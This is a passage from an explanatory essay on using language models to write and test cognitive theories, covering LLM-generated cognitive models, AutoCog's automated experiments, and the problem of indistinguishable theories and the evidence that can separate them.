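Other researchers have skipped the black-box model and had language models write the readable theory directly. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (2025), Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues gave a language model a description of an experiment and some participants' choices, and had it write three candidate cognitive models as Python functions. Software fitted these to a second group of participants. The researchers included the best model so far in the next prompt, and after ten rounds they scored the best one on a third group.

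They compared the winners with the best published models, using a criterion similar to AIC (again, lower is better).

| Task | Model written by a language model | Best published model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two products | 39.4 | 52.0 |
| Learning which option pays | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Planning two steps ahead | 432.5 | 437.4 |

The difference on the planning task was not significant. On a fourth task, which tested memory, the generated model also at least matched the published one. The generated models captured about as much of the explainable variation as Centaur did, and this is a better test than the one with Centaur because the final score used separate data.

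Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to model how humans and two other species learn which choices bring rewards in a classic task. The resulting programs outperformed the best existing models for all three species. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* produced its improved Number Game model with two agents, one that writes models and another that looks for cases where the current best model does not match people's responses.

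This is much like Ellis's account of learning, in which a language model proposes hypotheses that are then tested against data, except that here the hypotheses are about the mind. The method can work as long as the language model suggests good theories often enough, even if it doesn't think like a person.

A language model's own inductive bias still affects which theories it suggests. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tested whether a system called AutoCog could work out the known strategies that simulated participants followed. When the choices contained no noise, it recovered textbook strategies almost perfectly in five rounds. Some strange strategies, such as going against the majority of experts, took up to 20 rounds. Jagadish and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards standard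 theories, which more rounds can overcome. With real people, the true strategy is unknown, so researchers couldn't tell how many rounds were enough.

### Readable theories can be indistinguishable too

Writing a theory as a short program doesn't solve the sceptics' problem. Three of these projects studied choices between products with expert ratings and reached different accounts. Binz and colleagues' model mixes two strategies. Rmus and colleagues' model weights each expert by reliability and a discount factor. One of AutoCog's theories raises each expert's reliability to a power that varies from person to person.

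The first and third theories can predict the same preferred product for every possible pair of ratings, even though they sound like different accounts of the mind. This happens when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the power is 2. The first theory then gives the four experts relative weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56, and the third gives them 1, 0.79, 0.60 and 0.44. With these settings, the theories differ only in how strong they predict each preference will be.

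Changing the experts' reliabilities to 90%, 89%, 88% and 87% would distinguish the theories. The first theory uses only the order of the experts, so its weights would stay the same, and a person who followed it would still clearly prefer a product approved only by the best expert to one approved only by the second best. A person who followed the third theory would be almost indifferent, since its weights for these two experts would be 1 and 0.98.

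*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that accurate prediction is not enough, and that researchers should interpret a parameter as a trait, such as a person's learning rate, only if they can recover its value from behaviour. If two settings of a parameter lead to the same choices, researchers can learn little about the person from its fitted value.

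### Evidence beyond the choices

Records of people thinking aloud as they decide can separate theories that fit their choices equally well. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write cognitive models of risky decisions, either from the choices alone or from the choices and a think-aloud record. Adding the record improved the models' predictions of new data and changed the kind of model for 69.4% of participants. The shift was from models that compare the options directly towards models that give each option an overall value. So for most people in this study, using only the choices would have led to a different explanation.

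Binz and colleagues also tested whether people take longer to respond when a model is less certain what they will choose. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. This is evidence in Centaur's favour, because its training data did not include response times. But it isn't fully independent of the evidence from predicting choices, because people are slower on choices that are hard to predict.

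Comparisons with brain activity have a similar weakness. Centaur's internal representations predicted brain scans of people playing the treasure-hunt game better than Llama's did. The prediction was best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because Centaur is good at predicting the choice. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning on the task could also match the scans closely, so a close match is not enough to identify a model that works like the brain.

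A language model's internal activity may be more useful as a source of ideas. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent examines the human choices that a language model fits better than a classical model does. The agent also receives a summary of which parts of the language model were active, and it suggests a mechanism that the classical model might lack. The suggestion still has to be tested on people.

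Changing the task is a harder test than any of these, because a theory has to predict how behaviour will change. The extra examples that separated the two Number Game players are a simple case. Researchers could also change the order of the examples, or give people something else to remember while they work out the rule. They have to make the same change for both people and the model, which the misleading-instruction test did not do.

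The best evidence comes from predicting something that nobody has yet observed. AutoCog designs each experiment so that its two current theories predict different results, then recruits people online and revises the theory that did worse. Over five rounds and 250 participants, the error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. The system also produced a new idea, that people become less sensitive to a rating as it rises, so going from 1 to 2 matters more than going from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues registered the theory's distinctive predictions in advance and confirmed them with new participants.

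That is a success for the theory, but it doesn't show that the language model that wrote the theory shares the bias. To test for a shared bias in the same way, researchers could give GPT-5.2 a new sequence of Pattern Builder targets and record which helpers it saves where compression favours others. They could publish those choices before testing whether people save the same helpers.
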